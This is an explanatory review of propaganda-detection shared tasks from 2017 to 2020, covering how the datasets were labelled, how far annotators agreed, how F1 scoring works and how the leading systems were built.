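# Shared tasks on propaganda detection and what they have measured

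## How a propaganda-detection competition works

A propaganda-detection competition is a public contest in which research teams build software to find propaganda techniques in news articles, social media posts, memes or speeches. A technique is a named rhetorical device, such as emotionally loaded wording or the straw man argument. Researchers have run these contests since 2019. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, call such a contest a shared task because every team works on the same problem with the same data. In *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021) date some shared tasks to the 1980s and count 67 at three conferences in 2020. They note that other research areas call similar contests "challenges", "benchmarks" or "evaluation campaigns".

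### From training data to final ranking

The organisers collect texts, and human annotators mark the propaganda techniques in them. Once the annotators have settled their disagreements, the remaining marks become the gold labels, which serve as the answer key. Teams get one portion of the texts, the training data, with its gold labels, to train their systems to recognise each technique. They then practise on another portion, the development set, without seeing its labels. The organisers hold back a third portion, the test set, until the end.

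The 2020 competition on English news articles, described in *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020), was typical. In the first phase, teams could submit answers for the development set as often as they liked. Each team saw a score for every attempt, and a live public leaderboard showed each team's best score so far. The organisers then released the test articles and gave teams a few days to submit their answers. Teams could upload several versions, but they got no scores, and only the last upload counted for the final ranking.

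Organizers withhold the scores because a team that sees scores for fifty variants of its system will probably find one that happens to suit those particular articles. Its place on the leaderboard will then overstate how well the system does on other texts. The exact rules differ between contests. In a 2025 competition on Slavic languages, each team could submit up to five sets of answers per language, according to the BSNLP site.

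Organisers also publish the score of a baseline, a deliberately simple system that entrants ought to beat. In 2020, one baseline picked a random starting point in the article and a random length, and labelled the resulting text as propaganda. Another predicted the technique used in a phrase from the phrase's length alone. Beating baselines like these is weak evidence of skill, so a system's margin over a baseline is hard to interpret without knowing how the baseline worked.

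After the ranking, the organisers publish an overview of the task, and the teams publish system papers that explain what they built. *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026) started from 527 participants' papers for 26 contests held between 2023 and 2025, or about twenty per contest. Most of the scientific value lies in these papers if, as Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017) argue in *Sharing Is Caring*, research is the purpose of a shared task and competition is only a means of getting people to take part. They reviewed about 100 shared tasks from 2014 to 2016 and found that roughly 9% of teams never described their system. The reasons are unknown, but Nissim and colleagues think some teams may have withdrawn after a poor result. If so, the published record leans towards methods that worked.

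### SemEval and the organisers

Several of the propaganda competitions ran at SemEval, the International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation, a yearly series of shared tasks on the meaning of language. SemEval is under a special interest group of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society in the field. According to SemEval's *International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation 2019*, it grew out of SensEval, a series of tests on telling apart the senses of a word. The *Special Interest Group on the Lexicon (SIGLEX)* listing shows 280 papers in the 2024 proceedings.

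Groups of researchers propose SemEval's tasks, and outside experts review the proposals. The 2020 propaganda task came from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, two European universities and A Data Pro, a Bulgarian company whose staff did the labelling. The organizers of an accepted task must produce the data, check that the annotators agree with one another well enough, supply a baseline and a scoring program, run the competition website, and manage the participants' reviews of one another's system papers. This takes about a year. In its call for 2027 tasks, SemEval asked for proposals by April 2026 and training data by September, with the test period in January 2027 and the workshop that summer.

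Under that call, SemEval prefers a new task to a repeat, other things being equal, and organisers who want to repeat a task must justify it with, for instance, a new kind of text, a new measure or a much larger scale. This rule is sensible if the aim is to open up new problems, but it also gives organisers a standing reason to change the test between editions. That makes it hard to follow scores over time, because a score of 0.5 on one test is hard to compare with 0.6 on another.

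### Why the labels name techniques and leave intent aside

The 2020 organisers took their definition of propaganda from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, a nonprofit set up in New York in 1937 to teach Americans to recognise propaganda. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938) described propaganda as opinion or action by which people deliberately try to influence what others think or do, for ends they have fixed in advance. Under this definition, propaganda doesn't have to be false or bad. The Institute's *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (1939) says that the propagandist tries to put something across, "good or bad". *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) defines disinformation more narrowly, as false information that someone spreads in order to do harm.

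The word "deliberately" makes the 1938 definition hard to use for labeling texts, because a sentence rarely proves its author's purpose. Two people can write the same angry line about a minister, one because a government pays for it and the other because the minister has closed the local hospital. Da San Martino and colleagues argue in the survey that establishing intent requires looking beyond the individual text, for example at whether the accounts that spread a message are secretly working together. Annotators can, however, identify the rhetorical devices from the text itself.

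A second reason to ask about specific techniques is that annotators' politics can affect whether they see a text as propaganda. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) first tried asking ordinary people whether texts were propaganda, and found that they tended not to see it in texts that matched their own beliefs. A narrower question, such as whether a phrase pins an insulting label on somebody, presumably leaves less room for the reader's politics. The team then used professional annotators and gave them a list of 18 techniques.

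To be listed, a technique had to be one that annotators could judge from the article alone. This excluded card stacking, one of seven devices that the Institute had described in the 1930s. In card stacking, a writer selects facts to make the best or worst possible case, and nobody can see which facts are missing without consulting other sources. Some of the listed techniques can still require outside knowledge. A straw man argument replaces an opponent's position with a weaker one and attacks that instead, and a reader who does not know what the opponent really said may be unable to notice. To recognize exaggeration, a reader has to know roughly how large the thing really was.

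In *PropaInsight*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2024) tried to label intent anyway, arguing that a list of techniques does not capture what an author wants to achieve. They had an annotator read each of 79 news articles and write one sentence about the author's underlying goal. Only one person did each annotation task, so it is unclear whether a second reader would have seen the same goal. The scoring also barely separated the systems. It measured how similar in meaning a system's sentence was to the annotator's, and every system scored between 0.84 and 0.88 out of 1 on these articles, whether or not the researchers had trained it for the task. Their objection to technique lists seems fair, but the experiment doesn't yet offer competition organisers a usable alternative.

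The competitions measure how well a system matches the annotators' judgments about rhetoric, which is narrower than detecting propaganda. A system with a perfect score would flag loaded language in a charity appeal, and it could miss propaganda that works entirely by leaving things out. Some later organisers use the term "persuasion techniques" instead, which is arguably more accurate.

### One sentence, four jobs

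The following sentence is invented, but two of its phrases are examples from Da San Martino and colleagues (2019). The words an annotator would mark are in bold.

> The **congressweasels** answered with **childish shouting**.

The first marked phrase is name calling, which means attaching a label that the audience will hate or despise (or, less often, admire). The second is loaded language, wording chosen for its emotional force. Annotators record each marked phrase, called a span, as a pair of character positions. The spans here are 4–19 and 34–51, counting from zero, where the second number is the first position after the phrase.

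Competitions have asked systems to do four different jobs with material like this.

| Job | Correct answer for the sentence |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no detection | Yes, it contains at least one technique |
| Naming the techniques in a passage | Name calling; loaded language |
| Finding spans | 4–19; 34–51 |
| Finding and naming together | Name calling at 4–19; loaded language at 34–51 |

Yes-or-no detection is the most lenient task. A system gets full credit for a passage even if it detected only "congressweasels" or just guessed correctly. Slav-NLP's *Call for Participation* for the 2025 Slavic competition still set this task as the first of two subtasks, with whole paragraphs as the passages.

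Naming the techniques in a text is harder, but a system can name them correctly without showing that it found them in the right words. The 2020 organisers set a variant in which they supplied a marked phrase and the article around it, and asked only which technique the phrase used, so systems didn't have to find the phrase themselves. The organisers also had to release the test data in stages, because the phrases for the naming task would have given away the answers to the span-finding task.

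Unlike the other jobs, finding spans requires a rule for near misses. If the system marks "shouting" but leaves out "childish", organisers usually award partial credit by a formula. Finding and naming together is the hardest of the four jobs, because a system loses credit for getting either the place or the name wrong. Spans can also overlap. In "Can anyone trust these congressweasels?", the whole question uses the technique of casting doubt on somebody's credibility, and the last word is also name calling.

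A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which task it is for. A system might do very well at deciding whether a text contains propaganda and badly at finding the spans where it appears, even on the same articles.

### How the scores work

Nearly all the main scores are calculated from two ratios, precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's detections that are right, and recall is the share of the gold labels that the system finds. Suppose the annotators marked 20 phrases in an article, and a system marks 10, of which 8 are right. Its precision is 8/10, or 0.80, and its recall is 8/20, or 0.40. A system can easily raise one ratio at the expense of the other, for example by marking everything, which gives perfect recall, or by marking only one obvious insult, which may well give perfect precision.

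F1 combines the two into one figure between 0 and 1, which some papers print as 0 to 100. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the system above, F1 is 0.53, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.60. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system needs both good precision and good recall to get a good F1.

When a task covers several techniques, there are two ways to compute an overall score, and the choice between them can decide who wins. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all techniques and computes a single F1 from them. Macro-F1 computes an F1 for each technique and takes the plain average, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one.

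Suppose a test set has 100 snippets of text, 90 with loaded language and 10 with straw man arguments, and a system labels them all "loaded language". It is right 90 times. Each of its 10 mistakes counts as both a false detection of loaded language and a missed straw man, so pooled precision and pooled recall are both 0.90, and so is micro-F1. Micro-F1 always equals the share of correct answers when every snippet gets exactly one answer, as Da San Martino and colleagues point out for the 2020 task of naming techniques. For loaded language alone, precision is 0.90 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.95. For straw man arguments, F1 is 0 because the system found none. Macro-F1, the average of these two F1 scores, is about 0.47.

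Two more imaginary systems show how the measures can diverge. The "one lucky hit" system also answers "loaded language" nearly every time, but correctly identifies one straw man. The "balanced" system gets 75 of the 90 loaded phrases and 7 of the 10 straw men right, and mistakes the rest for the other technique.

| System | F1, loaded language | F1, straw man | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
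| Always "loaded language" | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| One lucky hit | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The balanced system comes last by micro-F1, behind a program that has learned only which technique is most common, but first by macro-F1. Most people who wanted a detector would surely choose the balanced system, which is a reason to prefer macro-F1. But a few answers can change macro-F1 a lot. In the middle row, one correct answer out of 100 raised the score by nine points on the 0-to-100 scale. When a technique has only a handful of examples in the test set, luck with two or three of them can reorder a ranking. Real data can be imbalanced too. In the 2020 news articles, loaded language was about twice as frequent as the next most common technique, and the organisers ranked systems on the naming job by micro-F1.

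## From labelling news outlets to labelling phrases, 2017 to 2019

The first large datasets for propaganda detection had labels for whole articles, not for individual phrases. Researchers picked a set of news outlets, looked up how a media-rating organisation had classified each one, and gave every article its outlet's label. This takes little work, because one judgment about a website provides labels for hundreds or thousands of articles. But the label describes the publisher, so a system trained on such labels can do very well by recognising publishers.

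### What a system learns from outlet labels

*Truth of Varying Shades* (Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, 2017) sorted news into four types: trusted, satire, hoax and propaganda. The trusted articles came from Gigaword, an archive of newswire text, and the rest came from seven websites that US News & World Report had listed as unreliable. Two of these, Natural News and Activist Report, supplied the propaganda. The team trained a classifier on the words and short word sequences in about 20,000 articles. All the propaganda in this training set came from Activist Report. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.91 on other articles from the same outlets. On articles from outlets not in the training data, F1 fell to 0.65, compared with 0.26 for random guessing.

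The training data contains only one propaganda outlet, Activist Report, so "propaganda" and "published by Activist Report" are the same label, and a classifier cannot learn to tell them apart from this data. It can use anything peculiar to the site as a cue, including the subjects it often covers. Rashkin and colleagues found that the strongest cues for propaganda included "truth" and "freedom", which might plausibly be related to propaganda, but also "vaccines", "syria" and "youtube". They took "youtube" as a sign that these outlets rely on video clips. Two years later, another team cleaned the data and removed 410 propaganda entries that consisted only of YouTube video titles, so part of that cue probably came from a downloading error.

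The second team, Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues (2019), tested in *Proppy* whether classifiers were learning to recognise an article's source. They relabelled the 2017 data as propaganda or not propaganda and compared several ways of describing a text to the classifier. Word sequences scored 0.91 on familiar outlets and 0.51 on new ones. Three-character sequences, which pick up prefixes, suffixes and punctuation habits, scored 0.96 and 0.53. A quarter of the articles from new outlets were propaganda, so a program that flagged every article would have scored 0.40. The best single description on new outlets was a set of 130 measures of features such as sentiment and complexity. It scored 0.64 there but trailed both kinds of sequence on familiar outlets, so scores on familiar outlets were a poor guide to choosing a method.

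A short paper by Barrón-Cedeño, Da San Martino and colleagues (2019), also called *Proppy*, presented the same system to users. It reported an F1 of 0.97 on the 2017 data, against 0.88 for word sequences, but gave no separate figure for new outlets. A reader who saw only that paper would have thought article-level propaganda detection was nearly solved.

Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues also built a larger dataset, QProp, which records the source of each of its 51,294 articles. The articles come from 104 outlets, with labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose volunteers rate news sources. Ten of the outlets, with 5,737 articles in total, were labelled propagandistic. In one experiment, the team set aside five of these ten for testing and trained on every combination of the other five, from single outlets to the full set. With one propagandistic outlet in training, a classifier using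 word sequences found almost nothing, averaging an F1 of 0.03. With all five, it reached 0.45. A classifier using character sequences rose from 0.35 to 0.64. Adding outlets also added articles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

The team concluded that style matters more than topic in detecting propaganda. The comparison does favour style, but the test articles still took their labels from their outlets, and nobody had checked whether the individual articles were propaganda. A classifier that did well on the five new outlets had learned what articles in that sort of outlet look like.

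Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, made such a check on a sample of 500 QProp articles, half of them labelled propaganda. Three people reread the articles. At least two of them agreed on 481, judging 135 to be propaganda and 346 not. Even if all 135 came from the outlets rated propagandistic, and the 19 dropped articles were propaganda from those outlets too, at least 96 of the 250 articles labelled propaganda (38%) were not propaganda in the readers' judgment. The readers' own agreement was only moderate at first (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and reached about 0.85 after they discussed their differences. Another group might therefore draw the line elsewhere, but it would have to draw it very differently for the outlet labels to fit the articles.

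### A competition with both kinds of label

A 2019 SemEval competition on hyperpartisan news used both kinds of label. Hyperpartisan articles take an extreme left-wing or right-wing position and ignore or fiercely attack opposing views. Such news is closely related to propaganda and poses the same labelling problem.

*SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues, 2019) supplied 754,000 articles labelled by publisher and 1,273 labelled individually. For the smaller set, three crowd workers rated each article on a five-point scale, and the organisers removed articles whose ratings clashed or came out as "not sure". They released 645 of the rest for training and kept 628 for the test, half of them hyperpartisan. In each dataset, the training and test articles came from different publishers, so a system couldn't benefit from recognising a familiar site. Teams submitted their software instead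 of their answers, and the organisers ran it on a server where nobody could look at the test articles.

Forty-two teams finished. They were scored on accuracy, the share of articles classified correctly, where a coin toss would score 0.5. The best accuracy was 0.822 on the article labels and 0.706 on the publisher labels, achieved by different teams. The table lists the top three teams on each test among those that entered both. Bertha von Suttner, Sally Smedley and the other names in the table are team names.

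| Team | Accuracy, article labels (rank) | Accuracy, publisher labels (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Bertha von Suttner | 0.822 (1) | 0.643 (8) |
| Sally Smedley | 0.809 (3) | 0.625 (11) |
| Tom Jumbo Grumbo | 0.806 (4) | 0.619 (13) |
| Tintin | 0.656 (27) | 0.706 (1) |
| Joseph Rouletabille | 0.725 (21) | 0.680 (2) |
| Brenda Starr | 0.575 (36) | 0.664 (3) |

The gap between 0.822 and 0.706 is weak evidence by itself, because most teams concentrated on the article labels and the organisers had made that test easier by removing disputed articles. The reversal of the ranking is stronger evidence. Tintin, which had tuned its system for the publisher labels, came first on those and 27th on the article labels.

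The winning team tried to use the 600,000 publisher-labelled training articles but found no way to gain from them, so it trained on the 645 labelled individually. Kiesel and colleagues name five teams that trained only on publisher labels, none of which placed higher than 20th on the article test. They conjecture that publisher labels are wrong for balanced reports on hyperpartisan sites and rants in respectable papers, the articles a system most needs in order to tell one-sided writing from a publisher's house style. The organisers had expected the quantity of data to outweigh these errors, but they ended by recommending that people label articles individually.

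### Building the Propaganda Techniques Corpus

In November 2019 Da San Martino and colleagues published the Propaganda Techniques Corpus (PTC), the dataset behind the first propaganda competitions. They thought outlet labels might still be useful for training systems, but not for testing them fairly. Labelling each article individually would have solved that problem, but they went further and had people mark phrases within the articles, partly so that a system could show a reader why it had flagged an article.

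The corpus has 451 articles, averaging 914 words. Six people recruited through A Data Pro labelled it. The team had considered using crowd workers, who did the labelling for the hyperpartisan competition, but decided against them for two reasons. Ordinary readers tend to overlook propaganda they agree with, and learning to spot 18 techniques takes too long for crowdsourcing, which suits small tasks that people can learn in minutes.

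The techniques are below, with the number of times each appears in the finished corpus.

| Technique | What the writer does | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Uses words with strong emotional force | 2,547 |
| Name calling, labelling | Attaches a label that the audience hates, fears or admires | 1,294 |
| Repetition | Repeats a message so that the audience will come to accept it | 767 |
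| Exaggeration, minimisation | Makes something seem much bigger or smaller than it is | 571 |
| Doubt | Questions the credibility of a person or thing | 562 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Stirs up anxiety about the alternative | 367 |
| Flag-waving | Plays on feeling for a nation or group | 330 |
| Causal oversimplification | Blames one cause, or a scapegoat, where there are several causes | 233 |
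| Slogans | Uses a brief, striking phrase | 172 |
| Appeal to authority | Treats a claim as true because an authority made it | 169 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Presents two options, or only one, when there are more | 134 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | Shuts down discussion with a stock phrase ("it is what it is") | 95 |
| Whataboutism | Accuses an opponent of hypocrisy instead of answering | 76 |
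| Reductio ad Hitlerum | Discredits an idea by tying it to a hated group | 66 |
| Red herring | Brings in something irrelevant | 48 |
| Bandwagon | Urges people to join in because everyone else has | 17 |
| Obfuscation, vagueness | Stays unclear on purpose | 17 |
| Straw man | Attacks a distorted version of the opponent's position | 15 |

Annotators used an on-screen flowchart. Its first question separated faulty reasoning from appeals to emotion, and later questions narrowed the choice to a single technique. They had instructions to mark the shortest passage containing the technique and to keep their own feelings about the article from influencing their annotations.

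In a trial run, four annotators independently marked the same six articles, and their agreement was so low that the team redesigned the procedure. It formed two groups, each with two annotators and a senior colleague called a consolidator, and gave each group about 220 articles. The two annotators read and marked each article separately, then met the consolidator to review everything either of them had marked and settle on the final (gold) labels. The whole corpus took 395 hours of work, or about 53 minutes per article, shared among three people.

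### How far the annotators agreed

Comparing two annotators' spans raises the same problem of near misses as scoring a system's spans. Da San Martino and colleagues used a measure called gamma. It starts by pairing each span from one annotator with the best-matching span from the other. A pair costs nothing if the two spans are identical, and more the further apart their boundaries are. If the measure takes labels into account, a difference in technique adds to the cost as well. A span with no partner also has a cost. The pairing with the lowest total cost gives the observed disagreement, and the measure then compares this with the disagreement that randomly placed annotations would produce:

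gamma = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Gamma is 1 when annotations are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance. The team calculated it once for the spans alone and once for the spans with their techniques.

| Comparison | Spans only | Spans and techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Annotator 3 and annotator 4 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
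| Annotator 1 and the final version | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Annotator 2 and the final version | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Annotator 3 and the final version | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Annotator 4 and the final version | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Gamma is a pessimistic measure, as the team points out, but they still considered 0.30 and 0.34 low. The higher figures, from 0.42 to 0.76 for spans, compare each annotator's original marks with a final version that the same annotator had helped to write. They show how much of that person's work was kept after the meeting, not that agreement improved. Nobody measured whether a second group, starting afresh, would have arrived at the same final version. In each group, the final version was also much closer to one annotator's marks than to the other's. That annotator may have been more careful or just more persuasive, and the figures don't show which.

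Including the technique labels lowers gamma only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.24 in the first group. The drop would have been much larger if the annotators had mostly marked the same phrases but labelled them differently. Da San Martino and colleagues concluded that annotators usually disagreed because one had missed something the other had marked. As evidence, they reported that only one annotator had marked 11,122 of the instances in the first reading, and that the groups kept 5,921 of these (53%) after discussion. The share kept ranged from 31% to 70% across individual annotators.

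"Missed" fits the 5,921 well enough, since the other annotator presumably accepted them once somebody pointed them out. It fits the other 5,201 badly, because one annotator saw a technique and the group decided that there wasn't one. So oversight explains roughly half of the solo marks, and different standards for where ordinary strong writing becomes propaganda probably explain much of the rest.

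The final version of the corpus has 7,485 instances. If the team counted these in the same way as the earlier count, nearly four in five of the gold labels marked phrases that only one of two trained professionals had noticed. A corpus with a single reader per article would have looked very different, and the competitions built on this one use gold labels that depend heavily on who annotated each article.

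### A lopsided corpus

Loaded language and name calling make up just over half of all the instances. Loaded language appears 2,547 times and bandwagon only 17. The count for repetition is high because annotators marked both the original phrase and each repeat. The team set aside 101 of the 451 articles for testing, which leaves only three or four test examples each of bandwagon, obfuscation and straw man if the rare techniques are spread evenly. The organisers of the 2020 competition cut the list of techniques to 14. Instances of loaded language average 24 characters and appeals to authority average 131, so a system has to find both single words and whole sentences.

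The choice of articles was also lopsided. The team had rejected outlet ratings as labels but still used them to decide what to collect. Of the 451 articles, 372 (82.5%) came from 13 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated as propagandistic, including all ten of QProp's propagandistic outlets. Freedom Outpost supplied 133 of the 372, and Frontpage Magazine and shtfplan.com together supplied another 111. The remaining 79 articles came from 36 other outlets, about two each.

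This made sense because a corpus needs examples, and annotators paid by the hour will find more techniques in Freedom Outpost than in a regional newspaper. But the corpus therefore contains rather little about how loaded language or doubt appears in ordinary journalism, where a detector would presumably be used most. Systems may also still benefit from the old shortcut of recognising the outlet. The team reports no rule against putting articles from the same outlet in both the training and the test data, so a system could gain something from learning one site's favourite insults. It would gain much less than before, because it now has to identify the right words.

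The first scores on the new corpus were far lower than those on outlet labels. Da San Martino and colleagues took BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, and trained it further on the marked articles. On the task of detecting whether a sentence contained any technique, BERT reached an F1 of 0.58, and a version the team designed for the purpose reached 0.61. A program that labelled every sentence as containing one scored 0.39. On the hardest task, finding the phrases and naming the technique in each, BERT scored 0.21 and the team's best system 0.23.

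## The first competitions on English news, 2019 and 2020

The first contest to use the phrase-level labels took place in January 2019, ten months before the corpus paper came out. The Hack the News Datathon ran for nine days, online and at sites in Sofia, Doha, Bangalore and Riyadh, according to QCRI, the Qatar institute that co-organised it. TU Darmstadt (2019), whose UKP Lab won, reported that 40 teams took part. The group Algolit (2019) listed three tasks in its notes from that week: judging whole articles, judging single sentences, and finding and naming each technique in the text. The best F1 score on the third task was 10.43 out of 100, as Da San Martino and colleagues reported in their overview of the 2020 competition.

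### NLP4IF-2019

Three of the corpus's creators ran a fuller competition later that year at NLP4IF, a workshop on natural language processing for internet freedom. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov (2019), in *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection*, describe two tasks. The first was to detect whether a sentence contained propaganda, and the second was to find each propagandistic passage and label it with one of 18 techniques. The organisers enlarged the corpus to 497 articles and held back 86 of them for the test. Ninety teams registered, of which 25 entered the first task on the test set and 12 entered the second.

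| Job | Winning team | F1 | Precision | Recall | Baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentences | ltuorp | 63.23 | 60.28 | 66.48 | 43.47 |
| Finding and naming together | newspeak | 24.88 | 28.62 | 22.00 | 0.00 |

The baseline for the sentence-level task used only the sentence's length. It worked fairly well, presumably because a long sentence has more room for a propaganda technique, and it outscored six of the 25 teams. The baseline for the joint task picked spans and techniques at random.

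Both winners used BERT. The ltuorp team trained it further to decide whether each sentence contained propaganda. The team also checked its settings on part of the training data to avoid fitting the system too closely to the development set. This may have helped, because the top four teams finished within one point of each other, and Tha3aroon, which had led on the development set with 68.83, came sixth on the test set with 61.38.

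The newspeak team used BERT to process one sentence at a time and give every word one of 20 labels: one for each technique, one for "no technique", and an auxiliary label. The training data contained thousands of examples of loaded language but only 13 of bandwagon, so the team presented the rare techniques to the system more often than they occurred. Da San Martino and colleagues call this crucial to the result. With only one label per word, the system couldn't mark name calling inside a longer expression of doubt. Because it processed each sentence separately, it also couldn't detect when a phrase repeated one from three paragraphs earlier.

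An overall score of 24.88 does not show how few techniques the systems could handle. *Fine-Tuned Neural Models for Propaganda Detection at the Sentence and Fragment levels* (Alhindi, Pfeiffer and Muresan, 2019) gives results by technique for a system that came fifth on the joint task with 13.1. On the test set, the system scored zero on 13 of the 18 techniques. Its highest score for any technique was 21.2, for appeal to authority. This was probably luck, because it had scored zero on the same technique on the development set.

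Alhindi and colleagues' system for judging sentences, which also came fifth, shows how much an F1 score can depend on a simple setting. By default, BERT labelled a sentence as free of propaganda if it gave that label a probability above 50%. Raising the threshold to 70% made the system flag more sentences and increased F1 by about five points, though the model itself was unchanged. Alhindi and colleagues also found duplicate articles in the data, and advertisements that the organisers had downloaded along with the text.

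### What SemEval-2020 changed

After systems scored low on finding propaganda phrases and naming their techniques together, the organisers split the task in two for SemEval-2020 Task 11. One subtask was to find the phrases, and the other was to name the technique used in phrases that were already marked.

Splitting the task raises scores even if the systems stay the same. BERT's F1 on the joint task in 2019 rose from 21.39 to 37.90 when Da San Martino and colleagues checked only the spans and ignored the techniques. The 2020 scores for either half therefore cannot be compared with the 2019 joint score of 24.88. Anyone using a detector would also need both halves, one feeding the other. The organisers showed this pipeline in their overview but never scored it as a whole.

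The organizers also cut the list of techniques from 18 to 14. They merged straw man and red herring with whataboutism, because all three divert attention from the argument, and merged bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum, because both judge an idea by who supports it. They dropped obfuscation, which did not fit any of the categories. The mergers gave systems more examples per category, but the examples in a merged category can look different. For instance, "Everyone is voting for her" and "only a communist would vote for her" fall into the same category but share little wording that a system could learn from.

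The 2020 data had 536 articles with 8,981 labelled snippets.

| Part | Articles | Snippets | Snippets per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 371 | 6,128 | 18 |
| Development | 75 | 1,063 | 18 |
| Test | 90 | 1,790 | 27 |

The training and development articles came from the existing corpus, and the 90 test articles were new ones from the same outlets. As an extra check on the test labels, at least three experts who had not done the original labelling reviewed every article and agreed on corrections.

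The last column, calculated from the published averages, suggests that this check changed more than a few labels. The test articles have about 50% more labels for their length than the training articles. The experts may have added techniques that the original annotators missed, which would fit the low agreement in the 2019 corpus, or the new articles may have contained more propaganda. The organisers don't report how many labels the experts added. If they added many, the test labels are more complete than the ones the systems learned from, and a system that labelled exactly as the training annotators did would have lost marks for the techniques they missed.

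Of the 250 teams that registered, 44 submitted answers for the test set, with 35 submitting for span finding and 31 for technique naming.

### Partial credit for near misses

The organisers took their partial-credit formula for span finding from their 2019 paper, where they had adapted it from plagiarism detection. The scorer first merges any overlapping spans, then compares each predicted span with each gold span and counts the characters they share:

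precision = sum of (shared characters / length of predicted span) / number of predicted spans

recall = sum of (shared characters / length of gold span) / number of gold spans

Suppose an article has two gold spans, of 20 and 10 characters, and a system predicts one span, which covers 10 characters of the longer one. Everything it marked was right, so its precision is 1. It found half of the longer span and none of the shorter one, so its recall is (0.5 + 0) / 2, or 0.25. F1 is then 0.40.

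The formula in the overview of the 2020 competition has the two lengths swapped, so it divides by the length of the gold span for precision and by the length of the predicted span for recall.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 paper | 10/10 = 1.00 | (10/20 + 0) / 2 = 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2020 overview, as printed | 10/20 = 0.50 | (10/10 + 0) / 2 = 0.50 | 0.50 |

The swap is almost certainly a misprint. Under the printed version, a system that marked the whole article as one span would cover both gold spans completely and get a precision of 20/20 + 10/10, or 2, although a share cannot exceed 1. The organisers write that merging overlapping spans keeps both ratios at or below 1, which is true only of the 2019 version. *Evaluation of Propaganda Detection Tasks*, a technical note by Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov on scoring the 2020 task, also gives the 2019 version.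 The instructions for the released scoring program, *Scorers for the Propaganda Techniques Corpus*, refer users to that note.

In the 2019 version, each predicted span counts equally in precision, whatever its length, so a team could raise its score by splitting the spans it was sure of. A system with one perfect span and one false one has a precision of 0.50. If it cuts the perfect span into four pieces, it has four correct predictions and one false one, and precision rises to 0.80 while recall hardly changes. The published descriptions of the three leading systems include no such splitting.

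### How the leading systems worked

Hitachi, ApplicaAI and aschern took the first three places in both tasks, though in different orders. All three used Transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT, as did all of the top ten teams in span finding.

Teams usually turned span finding into a word-labelling problem, because language models label words more easily than they pick out stretches of text. Each word gets B if it begins a span, I if it continues one and O if it is outside any span. In "The congressweasels answered with childish shouting", the correct labels are O B O O B I. A model that chooses each label separately can produce impossible sequences, such as an I straight after an O. All three teams therefore added a conditional random field (CRF), a final layer that scores the whole label sequence and learns from the training data which labels can follow which.

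Hitachi won span finding with the most elaborate system. For each word, it combined the output of a pre-trained language model, the word's part of speech, and whether the word belonged to a name. Further network layers took these as input and learned to predict three things at once: the B, I and O labels, the technique each word belonged to, and whether the sentence contained any technique. The competition required only the first, but the other two gave the network more to learn from in the same articles. Hitachi trained this design separately with six language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and combined the results. This method, called an ensemble, usually helps because different models make different mistakes.

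The Polish company Applica.ai, which entered as ApplicaAI, used self-training to get more training data. *ApplicaAI at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Jurkiewicz, Borchmann and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team trained RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, on the gold labels and used it to mark spans in 500,000 random sentences from the web. They then trained a new model on both the gold labels and the machine-made ones, and repeated the procedure twice with fresh sentences.

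After the competition, they checked which parts of this had mattered. A model's score depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers it starts from, so they trained each version ten times and scored it on the development set.

| Version | Average F1 | Best of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| With CRF | 47.4 | 48.2 |
| With self-training | 48.9 | 50.2 |
| With CRF and self-training | 49.1 | 51.7 |
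| With CRF and three rounds of self-training | 50.0 | 51.8 |

Self-training improved scores, and adding the CRF made no reliable difference in models that already used self-training. But chance could raise a run's score by about as much as either addition. With both, the best run beat the average by 2.6 points, more than the gap between Hitachi and ApplicaAI on the test set. Jurkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that a team competing for a leaderboard position can run many experiments and submit the best result without knowing whether the method or chance produced it.

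For technique naming, which ApplicaAI won, the team averaged the predictions of three models. The simplest was RoBERTa with markers inserted around the phrase to be classified. The second also gave more weight to mistakes on rare techniques during training. The third and most complex kept that weighting and added self-training and a small extra network that processed only the phrase. On its own, the third model scored slightly lower than the first in later tests (71.3 against 71.9), apparently because of self-training. The ensemble of all three reached 74.1. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging, and the paper's new ideas helped mainly by making the models different from one another.

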